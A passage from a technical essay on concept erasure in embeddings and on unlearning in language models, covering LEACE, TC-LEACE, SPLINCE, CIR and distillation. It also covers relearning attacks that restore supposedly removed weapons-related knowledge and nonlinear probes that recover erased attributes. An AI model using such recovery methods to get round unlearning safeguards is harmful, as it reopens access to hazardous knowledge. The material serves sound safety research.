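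where a is the accuracy of the best linear classifier and m is the share of the majority class. It is zero only if no linear classifier beats the majority class in accuracy, and equal class means don't guarantee that. On the linearly guarded square, the lender from an earlier section approves half of the women and none of the men, and that single decision carries 0.31 bits about gender. The theorem therefore doesn't cover every output of LEACE.

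Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a version for accuracy, which is easier to apply. If women and men are equally common and no linear classifier predicts gender with more than 50% + ε accuracy, then any linear yes-or-no classifier approves women and men at rates that differ by at most 2ε. If the best linear classifier for gender is 52% accurate, approval rates can differ by at most 4 percentage points. The bound holds even if most nurses are women and most surgeons are men, as long as the whole population is balanced.

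To test the theory, they erased gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies with RLACE, the adversarial linear method. Linear classifiers then predicted gender at most 2 points better than always guessing the majority class. For 15 random pairs of professions, they also trained classifiers to tell the two professions apart, and the predictions revealed far less about gender than the original vectors did. A yes-or-no classifier trained to reveal as much about gender as possible revealed more, which indicates that the erasure didn't generalize perfectly to new biographies.

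### Three or more answers

*Null It Out* and *Amnesic Probing*, both co-written by Ravfogel and Goldberg, had suggested that this protection extends to any number of labels, on the grounds that a language model's last layer is linear and so can't recover what linear erasure removed. The later paper finds this argument flawed, because the model then turns the layer's linear scores into probabilities or picks the highest one, and neither operation is linear.

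Suppose a classifier on the square has four labels, with weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). At the corner (1, 1), the scores are 2, 0, −2 and 0, so the classifier predicts label 1. Each of the other corners also gets its own label. Labels 1 and 3 go only to women, and labels 2 and 4 only to men, so the predicted label reveals the full bit of information about gender. If all the weights are five times as large, the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, gives the predicted label a probability above 99.9%.

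In the square example, three labels are enough for the predicted label to reveal gender. With the scores x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0 and −x₁ − x₂ − 1, every man gets the second label and every woman gets the first or the third. Ravfogel and colleagues prove a general version for any data that a set of flat boundaries can divide into single-gender regions.

*LEACE* acknowledges this leak but notes that stacking a second classifier on the first one's predictions makes the setup nonlinear. That is correct, but stacked decisions are common. For example, a recruiter who treats candidates differently according to their predicted profession acts as a second stage.

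Ravfogel and colleagues trained two linear classifiers together on the biographies. The first gave each erased vector one of K labels, with K between 2 and 64, and the second guessed gender from the label. With four to eight labels, the pair recovered almost all the information about gender. But the labels were learned specifically to reveal gender and were not professions. The pair also amounts to a small neural network with K hidden units, so the result resembles the earlier successes of nonlinear attackers. It proves that a classifier with several labels can leak gender on real data. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that an ordinary profession classifier leaks as much.

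### When more layers follow

Linear erasure is less reliable at an intermediate layer than at the last one, because the layers after it are nonlinear and can turn a nonlinear dependence into a linear one. For example, a layer with the two hidden units from the first section maps both men on the square to (0, 0) and the two women to (2, 0) and (0, 2). The class means were equal before the layer but differ after it, so a logistic regression on the layer's output predicts gender.

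Concept scrubbing would fit a new eraser at this point. LEACE moves the women to (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), and the men to (0.5, 0.5), which makes the means equal again. But the difference between the two coordinates is now 2 or −2 for women and 0 for men, so the next layer can separate the two groups again by taking its absolute value. In principle, a network can carry a concept through any number of scrubbed layers this way. Each layer of a transformer, the usual design of language models, also contains a nonlinear stage, so it could rebuild the concept and use it before the next eraser is applied.

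*LEACE* erased part of speech from one BERT layer at a time and measured how well the model still predicted words. Erasure changed little up to layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, although linear probes read part of speech best at earlier layers. *LEACE* concludes that the model uses part of speech mainly in layer 11. The results could also arise because the remaining layers rebuild the information after an early erasure, but too few layers remain to do so after a late one. With iterative nullspace projection, the effect peaked at layer 6, but that method removes far more dimensions, so its effect is harder to attribute to part of speech.

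### Does a direction hold everything?

Measurements on real vectors support the idea that concepts lie along directions, but not that deleting the direction is enough. He and colleagues used RAD-DINO, a chest X-ray encoder, and scored predictions by AUROC (0.5 is chance). On the original vectors, logistic regression detected a collapsed lung with an AUROC of 0.907 and a small neural network with 0.918, so a linear classifier could recover almost everything the network could.

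After LEACE erased the presence of a chest tube, logistic regression detected the collapsed lung with an AUROC of only 0.731, but the neural network still reached 0.897. Much of the information the linear classifier lost was still in the vectors in a form the neural network could use. In the same study's tests on celebrity photographs, linear attackers recovered the erased attribute with an average AUROC of 0.54 to 0.55, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The attackers described earlier also often succeeded on current language models after LEACE. A successful linear probe therefore shows that a direction carries the concept, but doesn't show whether other patterns carry it too.

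These other patterns matter more if the reader is trained on the erased vectors, because a nonlinear classifier can then learn to use them. A frozen layer learned its weights while the direction was intact, so it may never have learned to use them. This is the best remaining argument for linear erasure inside a frozen model.

But even a frozen model can depend on a feature that is encoded only nonlinearly. One small text classifier, built as an interpretability puzzle, predicts eight yes-or-no features, including whether a text mentions food and whether it mentions a country, each with more than 95% accuracy. In one of its middle layers, linear probes detect seven of the features with AUROCs of at least 0.995. For the eighth, country, a linear probe scores 0.487 and a small neural network scores 0.987. The layer stores food and country on a single axis. The sign of the coordinate gives food,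 and its distance from zero gives country. LEACE would remove almost nothing if used to erase country from this layer, yet the classifier's later layers read the feature correctly.

Training against a linear adversary can produce such an encoding too. In a variant of the puzzle, the network was trained to predict country while hiding it from a linear classifier. A linear probe scored 0.519 and a nonlinear one 0.974, and the network's accuracy on country was 94.9%. *LEACE* had warned that if concept scrubbing were used during training, the optimizer might respond by encoding the concept nonlinearly. Both networks are constructed cases, so they don't show how often this happens.

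### Equal averages overall, unequal averages among nurses

Linear guardedness also doesn't ensure that a linear classifier treats groups equally. It equalizes group averages over the whole population, but fairness questions are often about people in the same position. One common measure compares the shares of female and male nurses whom the classifier correctly identifies as nurses. On the BERT biographies, *LEACE* reports a typical gap across all professions of 0.198 before erasure and 0.084 after it. Refitting the profession classifier, still a logistic regression, on the erased vectors raised the gap to 0.158, while accuracy rose only from 77.3% to 78.1%.

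He and colleagues use the term conditional leakage for the information the vectors carry about a concept among people with the same task label. As shown earlier, if the task label and the concept are related, a linear eraser can't hide the concept both overall and within each task group without destroying the linear signal for the task. They also worked out how this affects a downstream score.

Take a linear score for collapsed lungs that is higher by d, on average, for collapsed lungs than for healthy ones, both among patients with a chest tube and among those without. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of collapsed lungs with and without a tube, and m₁ and m₀ the average scores of healthy lungs in the two groups. Linear guardedness requires equal overall averages,

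m₁ + π₁d = m₀ + π₀d, so m₁ − m₀ = −(π₁ − π₀)d.

The eraser therefore has to lower the scores of everyone with a tube. He and colleagues used 19,237 X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. Of the X-rays with a tube, 88% show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The reduction must therefore be 0.77d, which leaves the score of a treated collapsed lung only 0.23d above that of a healthy lung without a tube.

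Measured results on new patients show the same pattern. The table's first three rows are for a linear classifier that detects collapsed lungs, and the last two are for the better of a linear and a nonlinear attacker that tries to detect the tube. The last column gives results for the alternative method that He and colleagues propose.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, all patients | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
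| Untreated collapsed lung vs. healthy, no tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Treated collapsed lung vs. healthy, no tube | 0.949 | 0.614 | 0.887 |
| Tube, attacker doesn't know the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within each diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the linear classifier has trouble with exactly the collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated. The last two rows show the size of the leak described earlier. Without the diagnosis, an attacker scores 0.804, below the 0.886 that the diagnosis alone would give, but within each diagnosis the attacker still scores 0.771.

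Full independence has the same problem. Suppose the vectors carried no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis gives. Then the vectors of patients with a tube would be a mixture of 88% collapsed-lung vectors and 12% healthy-lung vectors, and for patients without a tube the mixture would be 11% and 89%. These mixtures are identical only if collapsed and healthy lungs have the same distribution of vectors, which would make the vectors useless for the diagnosis. An eraser that achieves independence and keeps the task must therefore leave conditional leakage whenever the two labels are related.

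### Erasing within each group

He and colleagues respond with task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which equalizes the average vectors with and without a tube separately among collapsed and among healthy lungs. It deletes at most two directions, one for each diagnosis, and applies the same map to every vector, so it can be used on new patients without knowing their diagnosis. It deliberately gives up linear guardedness over the whole population, so the vectors may still reveal as much about the tube as the diagnosis implies.

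On the X-rays, TC-LEACE cut the linear classifier's loss in AUROC by 76%, from 0.176 to 0.042, with about the same conditional leakage as LEACE. It does not stop nonlinear attackers, as the last row of the table shows. On new patients, even a logistic regression that knew the diagnosis did slightly better after TC-LEACE (0.624) than after LEACE (0.606), probably because only about 100 patients with a healthy lung and a tube were available to estimate one of the directions. When He and colleagues fitted the erasers on the released vectors, the same kind of attacker scored 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE.

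The benefit depends on the task and concept being strongly related. Across 85 pairs of attributes in the celebrity photographs, most of them weakly related, the improvement was not significant under the test that He and colleagues had chosen in advance. In the most strongly related third of pairs, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons of people across the two groups.

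### Preserving the task signal

Holstege and colleagues keep the original target of guardedness over the whole population. Their method, SPLINCE, tries to protect the task by preserving the vectors' exact covariance with the task label while setting their covariance with the concept to zero. This is possible unless the two covariances point in the same direction.

A small example shows how SPLINCE differs from LEACE. Suppose a vector has two uncorrelated coordinates (a, b) with variance 1, gender covaries only with a, and the task label covaries equally with both. LEACE changes (a, b) to (0, b), which removes the first coordinate's covariance with the task label. SPLINCE changes it to (b, b), which has no covariance with gender and the same covariance with the task label as before. As explained earlier, a linear classifier retrained without a penalty on large weights makes the same predictions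 from either output, but a frozen layer that adds the two coordinates computes b after LEACE and 2b after SPLINCE. SPLINCE also changes the vector more, with a mean squared change of 2 instead of 1.

SPLINCE therefore matters most for frozen language models. Holstege and colleagues gave Llama models sentences about a profession and measured whether the next word was more likely to be *he* or *she*. Each profession had a stereotype score (high for *plumber*) and a factual score (high for *waiter*, low for *waitress*). They aimed to erase the stereotype from the last layer's vectors and keep the factual gender. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of *he* over *she*, so 1 means no effect.

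| Model | Score | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Stereotype | 3.59 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama 2 7B | Factual | 15.71 | 12.14 | 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | Stereotype | 3.84 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Llama 2 13B | Factual | 20.2 | 16.32 | 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | Stereotype | 3.98 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3 8B | Factual | 19.02 | 7.68 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly removed the effect of the stereotype, and SPLINCE kept more of the factual effect than LEACE in every model. But even though SPLINCE kept the covariance, the factual effect still changed, growing by more than half in the two Llama 2 models and shrinking by almost a third in Llama 3.

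SPLINCE faces the same conflict over conditional leakage. Because it keeps the linear task signal and guards the concept overall, it must leave a difference within at least one task group if the two labels are related. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that SPLINCE and LEACE differed by at most 0.009 in AUROC for retrained linear readers. Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, and they have no theory of when preserving the covariance helps.

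## When does a fix count as deletion and when as concealment?

After iterative nullspace projection, a linear classifier could no longer tell male from female words, but a small neural network still recovered gender from the same vectors. The claim that the projection removed gender therefore holds for the linear classifier but not for the network. Such a claim is incomplete without a description of the adversary, meaning who tries to recover the concept and with what means.

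An eraser deletes a concept if its output is statistically independent of the concept, so that no classifier can recover it. It conceals the concept if no classifier in a stated class can recover it but some other classifier can. Gonen and Goldberg argued that early debiasing methods concealed gender bias instead of removing it, and by this definition most linear erasure is concealment too. That alone doesn't make linear erasure worthless, because people rely on some forms of concealment every day.

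### Five choices that describe an adversary

The adversary class determines which functions an attacker may compute. Four other choices also affect whether an attack succeeds.

| Choice | Weak adversary | Strong adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Function class | Linear classifiers | Any function |
| Labelled examples | None or a few | As many as the attacker wants |
| Computing power | Seconds on a laptop | Unlimited |
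| Access | Outputs of the system | Outputs, activations and weights |
| Training after the fix | No, the classifier is fixed beforehand | Yes, on the treated vectors or model |

Strengthening any one setting can only help the attacker, so protection against a strong adversary also protects against every weaker one. But some adversaries can't be ranked, such as a linear classifier trained on a million vectors and a neural network trained on twenty. On the square of four points, the network can succeed because twenty examples almost always include all four corners, while logistic regression learns nothing from any number of examples. If the concept is a weak linear signal spread over 768 coordinates, the linear classifier will find it, but the network won't have enough data.

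He and colleagues specify these settings for hospitals that share chest X-rays as vectors. Their attacker may use any kind of model, trains it after the erasure, and already knows whether some of the patients in the release had a chest tube. A participating hospital could be such an attacker, since it has clinical records for its own patients. The attacker doesn't need access to the eraser, because it can train on the released vectors and the known labels. A full description of the attacker also includes side information, such as each patient's diagnosis.

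### Independence and encryption

The best argument for reserving the word "removed" for independence is that it requires no assumptions about the attacker. Every weaker definition depends on a guess about which classifiers people will train, how many labels they will have and what methods they will invent later. Whoever makes that guess may benefit from assuming a weak attacker, since this makes the product look safer. Independence also holds after any further processing of the vectors, while linear guardedness can be lost.

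Encryption fails this standard. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with a published key, but only the owner of a matching private key can decrypt it efficiently. As the earlier RSA example showed, an attacker with unlimited time can decrypt it too. Together, the ciphertext and the public key therefore determine the message and carry all of its information:

I(M; C, K) = H(M),

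where M is the message, C the ciphertext and K the public key. Measured by mutual information, the encryption has removed nothing. Banks and hospitals still send confidential data this way, because they believe that no attacker can do the computation.

Goldwasser and Micali (1984) made this kind of trust precise in *Probabilistic Encryption*. A scheme is semantically secure if, for any efficient algorithm that computes something about the message from the ciphertext, another efficient algorithm can do almost as well without the ciphertext. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some power of the key length, and "almost" allows an advantage that shrinks faster than one over any power of the key length. This closely resembles guardedness, with all efficient algorithms as the adversary class and the best efficient guess without the ciphertext as chance level.

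Semantic security limits only the attacker's computing power and allows nearly every strong setting in the table. The attacker knows the encryption method, can produce any number of labelled ciphertexts with the public key, and can design the attack after seeing all of this. Only the private key stays secret. A semantically secure scheme therefore has to add randomness. If the same word always produced the same ciphertext, an attacker who knew the message was either "woman" or "man" could encrypt both words and see which result matched.

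Concealment can be enough to protect information when there is good reason to believe that attackers can't exceed the stated limit. The independence view is right that encryption conceals a message without deleting it, but it doesn't follow that only deletion protects.

### Which limits are justified?

A limit on the computing power used to recover information is justified if exceeding it is infeasible. A limit on function class needs a similar justification, and there is usually none for considering only linear probes, because training a small nonlinear network takes little compute.

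Recovering gender from Llama-3.2-3B after LEACE takes far less computation than finding a cipher key by trying every possibility. The small network that recovered it in *MANCE* has about 393,000 weights in its first layer. Even if each of its 200 training steps used all 7,200 examples, training would take roughly 3.4 trillion arithmetic operations, which a graphics card performing ten trillion per second would finish in less than a second. A 128-bit key, a standard length for ciphers, has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. Trying them all at one per operation would take the same card about 10¹⁸ years.

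Linear erasure doesn't stop an attacker from training a nonlinear model. Its usual defence is that it comes with an exact theorem, that anyone can check it by comparing class means, and that it changes the vectors very little. These are advantages if the model used on the vectors is known to be linear. But in He and colleagues' setting, the hospital expects even its authorized recipients to train linear or nonlinear models for the diagnosis, so it can't plausibly assume that a curious recipient will use only a linear model to look for the chest tube.

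Some limits on recovering information come from how a system is deployed. If the vectors never leave a company's server and only a single frozen classifier uses them, outsiders have no vectors to train on. This limit lasts only as long as the company controls access. Computational limits can expire too. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA, so someone who stores ciphertexts today could decrypt them once such a computer exists. Released embeddings carry a similar risk of later recovery, because no one can take back the copies.

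### Matching the adversary to the purpose

Suppose a bank scores loan applications with one frozen classifier and wants it to approve women and men at the same rate. The adversary class then contains only that classifier, and nobody trains anything after the fix. The bank can test the fix by running the classifier and comparing approval rates. With 10,000 women and 10,000 men, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.7 percentage points. Even if a neural network could recover gender from the same vectors, the fix would still meet the bank's goal, because no such network is applied to them.

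This justification no longer holds once the bank retrains the classifier. The adversary class then includes every classifier that the new training could produce, and training will favour one that uses the remaining traces of gender if they help predict the recorded outcomes. In the biographies, refitting the profession classifier after LEACE brought back much of the gap between women and men. A company that supplies vectors to many customers has the same problem from the start, because it doesn't know what they will train.

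To keep released embeddings private, the hospital has to assume an attacker who is strong in every respect except perhaps computing power, so LEACE isn't enough. It would need a limit on what any attacker could recover, such as the certificates available for encoders that sort people into a few cells. Both these encoders and full independence can greatly reduce accuracy. The hospital could also leave the embeddings unchanged, keep them on its own server, and return only the diagnosis.

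Causal tests are different because too strong an adversary also spoils the result. A researcher who erases part of speech to see whether a language model uses it should remove exactly the part-of-speech information that the model's later layers could recover. If some of it remains, the model may keep using it and so appear not to need it. Full independence, which defeats every adversary, would remove too much, because a vector that identifies the word *table* also reveals that the word is probably a noun. The vector could no longer identify the word, and the model's predictions would collapse whether or not it uses part of speech as such.

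No standard eraser targets precisely this class. Linear erasure only approximates it, and does so better at the last layer than at earlier ones.

### The question returns for model weights

The same dispute has returned in research on unlearning, which changes a trained language model so that it no longer has certain knowledge, such as private data or facts useful for building weapons. Retraining the model without the relevant text is usually too expensive, so unlearning methods adjust the existing weights. A method might stop the model from giving an answer but leave it in the weights.

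Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal as independence. Let Z be the answer to a question, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method. The method removes the answer if

I(U(θ); Z) = 0.

The World Health Organization, for example, was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, training would have produced different weights. After successful unlearning, nobody could tell from the weights which of the two years the training text had contained. The definition covers only facts that a model can't guess from general knowledge, since it might otherwise work out the answer again.

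Roger argues in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM* that removing information from a model would help against some kinds of misuse. If a model would make bioweapons easier to build because it has memorized certain facts, removing those facts removes that danger. He and Deeb concede that safety may not strictly require removal, because making the facts hard enough to reach could suffice. But they worry that researchers can't try every way of reaching the facts, and therefore overestimate how hard it is.

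### Outputs, activations and weights

Testing a model's hidden states can give a different result from testing its answers. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) treats a model as a backbone, which computes hidden states, and a decoder, which turns them into words. Making the decoder insensitive to a fact can bring the information about it in the output close to zero, but this doesn't change the information in the hidden states, which depends only on the backbone. An evaluator who reads only the answers can't distinguish a model that lost the fact from one whose decoder is insensitive to it.

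Probing the hidden states isn't enough either. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes a model's activations on dangerous text in a random direction and is designed to keep its other activations unchanged. Deeb and Roger note that probes on RMU models don't reach high accuracy, although other researchers have extracted the knowledge with specially written prompts. A probe can miss this knowledge because the prompts change what the model computes, and the probe uses only the activations for the inputs it is given.

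A score below chance can also reveal remaining knowledge. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect answer at intermediate layers. After one common unlearning method, the correct answer had the higher probability only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An attacker who reversed every choice would be right about 80% of the time. If each of the two answers is equally likely to be correct, 80% accuracy implies at least 0.28 bits of information, by the bound from the section on usable information. The method had trained the model to avoid the correct answer, which requires some trace of what that answer is. The alternative method in *Erase or Hide?* brought the score to about 50%, as removal should in this test, though other tests could still detect the knowledge.

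### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger's test gives the attacker the weights and some of the removed facts. The simplest version of such a test would retrain the model on all of them and measure how quickly it learns them again, but retraining then teaches the answers, and it is hard to say how quickly a model without the knowledge would have learned. They avoid this by splitting the facts. In each dataset:

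1. They unlearned five groups of 157 independent facts.
2. They retrained the model on four of the groups, or 628 facts.
3. They tested it on the remaining 157.

Knowing the first 628 facts shouldn't help anyone guess the test facts. If retraining the model on those 628 raises its accuracy on the test facts anyway, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, and retraining only made the model use it again.

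They mainly tested Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta. The model had learned the facts in its original training, and they came from three sources: dates of twentieth-century events; MMLU, a broad exam benchmark; and WMDP, a benchmark of questions related to biological and cyber weapons. Besides RMU, they tried a method that raises the model's error on the unwanted facts while preserving its performance on other text, and one that trains it on wrong answers. They considered only settings that reduced accuracy on other material by at most 5%.

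The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the test facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. It exceeded 88% for every method on all three sources. Because the questions are multiple-choice, a model that has lost the facts completely can still get some right by guessing. If the original model scores 65% and guessing among four options gives 25%, complete removal corresponds to a rate of 38%. A rate of 88% then means an accuracy of 57%, which preserves about 80% of the original model's advantage over guessing.

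Accuracy on the dates after retraining stayed high even when Deeb and Roger made RMU so strong that accuracy on other material fell to 25%.

The results differed for random birthdays, which Deeb and Roger invented and taught to the model shortly before unlearning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so these two methods probably removed most of what the model knew about them. Deeb and Roger suspect that recently taught facts change the weights only superficially. If so, tests on such facts make unlearning look more effective than it is for knowledge from the original training, though this comparison is based on a single dataset.

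They also checked whether the test can detect knowledge known to be present. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then trained only the second half to hide some of those birthdays. The hiding step left the first half unchanged, so the knowledge was still there. Retraining the model on some of the hidden birthdays raised its accuracy on the others from 35% to 83%.

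A low score in this test still doesn't prove removal. Deeb and Roger expect the test to miss knowledge if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the model, because retraining on some facts would not expose the others. The test also needs facts that don't help predict one another, so it can't measure whether a model has lost a general skill such as programming.

### The same outputs, different weights

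Later experiments compared unlearned models with models that never had the knowledge. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) made image classifiers forget particular training examples, which lowered accuracy on those examples to about 50%. Further training on only the remaining examples brought it back to nearly 100%. A classifier trained from scratch without the forgotten examples stayed at 50%.

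In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one, the oracle, only on the English. They then trained the first model to match the oracle's outputs in both languages until the difference was close to zero. When they later trained both models on Korean, the first learned it much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialized network trained to match the oracle's outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

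The model that had known Korean and the new network behaved almost identically, so the difference must be in their weights. An unlearning method can therefore make a model's outputs match those of a model that never saw the data while only concealing the knowledge.

### Methods that claim to remove more

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute the failures to damaged general knowledge. When they trained a model to forget that the capital of France is Paris, this also disrupted the fact that the capital of Spain is Madrid, 84% as strongly. Much of what unlearning broke was general knowledge that both facts depend on. An attacker who retrains the model on related facts repairs this knowledge and thereby recovers the unwanted facts.

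Their method, CIR, finds the directions common to many texts in the model's activations and gradients, and removes them before computing each weight update. The remaining updates mostly affect what is specific to the unwanted facts. In 50 runs, retraining reversed only the unlearning done after the model's loss on other text had risen by more than 0.1%. Sondej and Yang say this explains why Deeb and Roger, who allowed a 5% disruption, saw almost no lasting effect. The pattern supports their explanation, but they found the 0.1% threshold by trial and error, and Deeb and Roger's limit applied to accuracy, not loss.

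The CIR paper reports that CIR reduced accuracy, measured after retraining, by over 30 times as much as the best earlier method did. The ratio is large partly because the earlier method had hardly any lasting effect. If accuracy can fall only from about 64% to the 25% expected from guessing, a drop one-thirtieth the size of CIR's is at most a little over one percentage point.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, repeated Deeb and Roger's test with Llama-3.1-8B. They also extended CIR with minor component unlearning (MCU), which applies the unlearning to directions in which the activations vary little. The table shows accuracy on the test facts. Both CIR and MCU use Sondej and Yang's loss here, which targets the layers thought to store facts.

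| Facts | Method | Original model | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | RMU | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Cyber | CIR | 57.6% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Cyber | CIR and MCU | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% |
| Biology | RMU | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| Biology | CIR | 64.0% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| Biology | CIR and MCU | 64.0% | 22.8% | 26.4% |
| Dates | RMU | 68.4% | 33.0% | 64.3% |
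| Dates | CIR | 68.4% | 32.7% | 39.4% |
| Dates | CIR and MCU | 68.4% | 25.9% | 30.9% |

These results confirm Deeb and Roger's finding for RMU and qualify it for newer methods. With CIR and MCU, most of the lost accuracy was not recovered, and the MMLU score, which measures general knowledge, fell only slightly, from 65.1% to between 63.8% and 64.7%. RMU lowered that score to between 45.5% and 56.8% but removed less information, which fits Sondej and Yang's view that damaging a model differs from removing information from it.

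But the explanation that Xiao and colleagues give for MCU's success is partly about effort. In their simplified model of retraining, the share of a change that an attacker reverses along one direction is

1 − exp(−cσ²T),

where σ² is the variance of the activations in that direction, T the number of training steps and c a constant. When the attacker has reversed 90% of the change in one direction, they have reversed only 2.3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Reaching 90% there takes 100 times as many steps. If this were the whole explanation, MCU would conceal knowledge from attackers with limited computing power, and a factor of 100 is a tiny margin compared with encryption. Xiao and colleagues add that small directions mostly hold details of single examples, so training on other examples wouldn't restore them however long it lasted. That would be closer to deletion, but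 the argument depends on an approximation of how networks learn.

### Copying behaviour into a new network

In their other approach, Lee and colleagues first apply ordinary unlearning, then train a network with random starting weights to copy the unlearned model's outputs, a process called distillation. In their language and arithmetic experiments, the copies relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than the unlearned originals, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never learned them.

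A general reason to expect this is that the new network learns only from the distillation text and the old model's outputs on that text. By the data-processing inequality, its weights can't contain more information about the removed facts than those two sources together. Adjusting the old weights has no such limit. The argument doesn't prove deletion, because the text may mention the facts, and the outputs, which are full lists of probabilities over many texts, may still contain traces of them.

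The drawback is that training a new network takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues therefore also tried a version that mixes the old weights with random noise and then repairs the damaged network by distillation. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, with 60–80% of the computation. For the WMDP questions, they damaged the network less and used very little text to repair it. The method resisted retraining better than unlearning alone, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The information limit no longer applies to this version because it keeps part of the old weights.

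### What a retraining test can miss

A model that resists one kind of retraining may not resist another, just as information that one probe fails to recover may be recoverable by a different probe. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) compared retraining on texts about the same topic as the forgotten facts with retraining on texts that were similar only in sentence structure. After one unlearning method, the texts on the same topic restored none of the forgotten keywords, while the texts with similar structure restored them quickly. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) found that resistance to retraining on the forgotten subject can differ markedly from resistance to training on other subjects.

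A retraining test can also overstate what a model regained. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a forum post, classified only 40–47% of the answers behind the recovered WMDP accuracy as genuine. The others came with contradictory reasoning or broken text. This matters for misuse, because someone who wants instructions gets little from a model that can only pick the right option. It matters less for Deeb and Roger's definition, because if the facts really are independent, a score reliably above that of a model that never knew them shows that information remained, even if the model can't explain its choice.

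Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data comes closest to deletion, since the new weights never depended on that data. However, *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts the data by querying the models from before and after retraining. The new model alone may carry no information about the deleted text, but differences between the two models' outputs can point to what the developer removed. Retraining therefore doesn't protect the people in the data if the company has already published the old model's weights.
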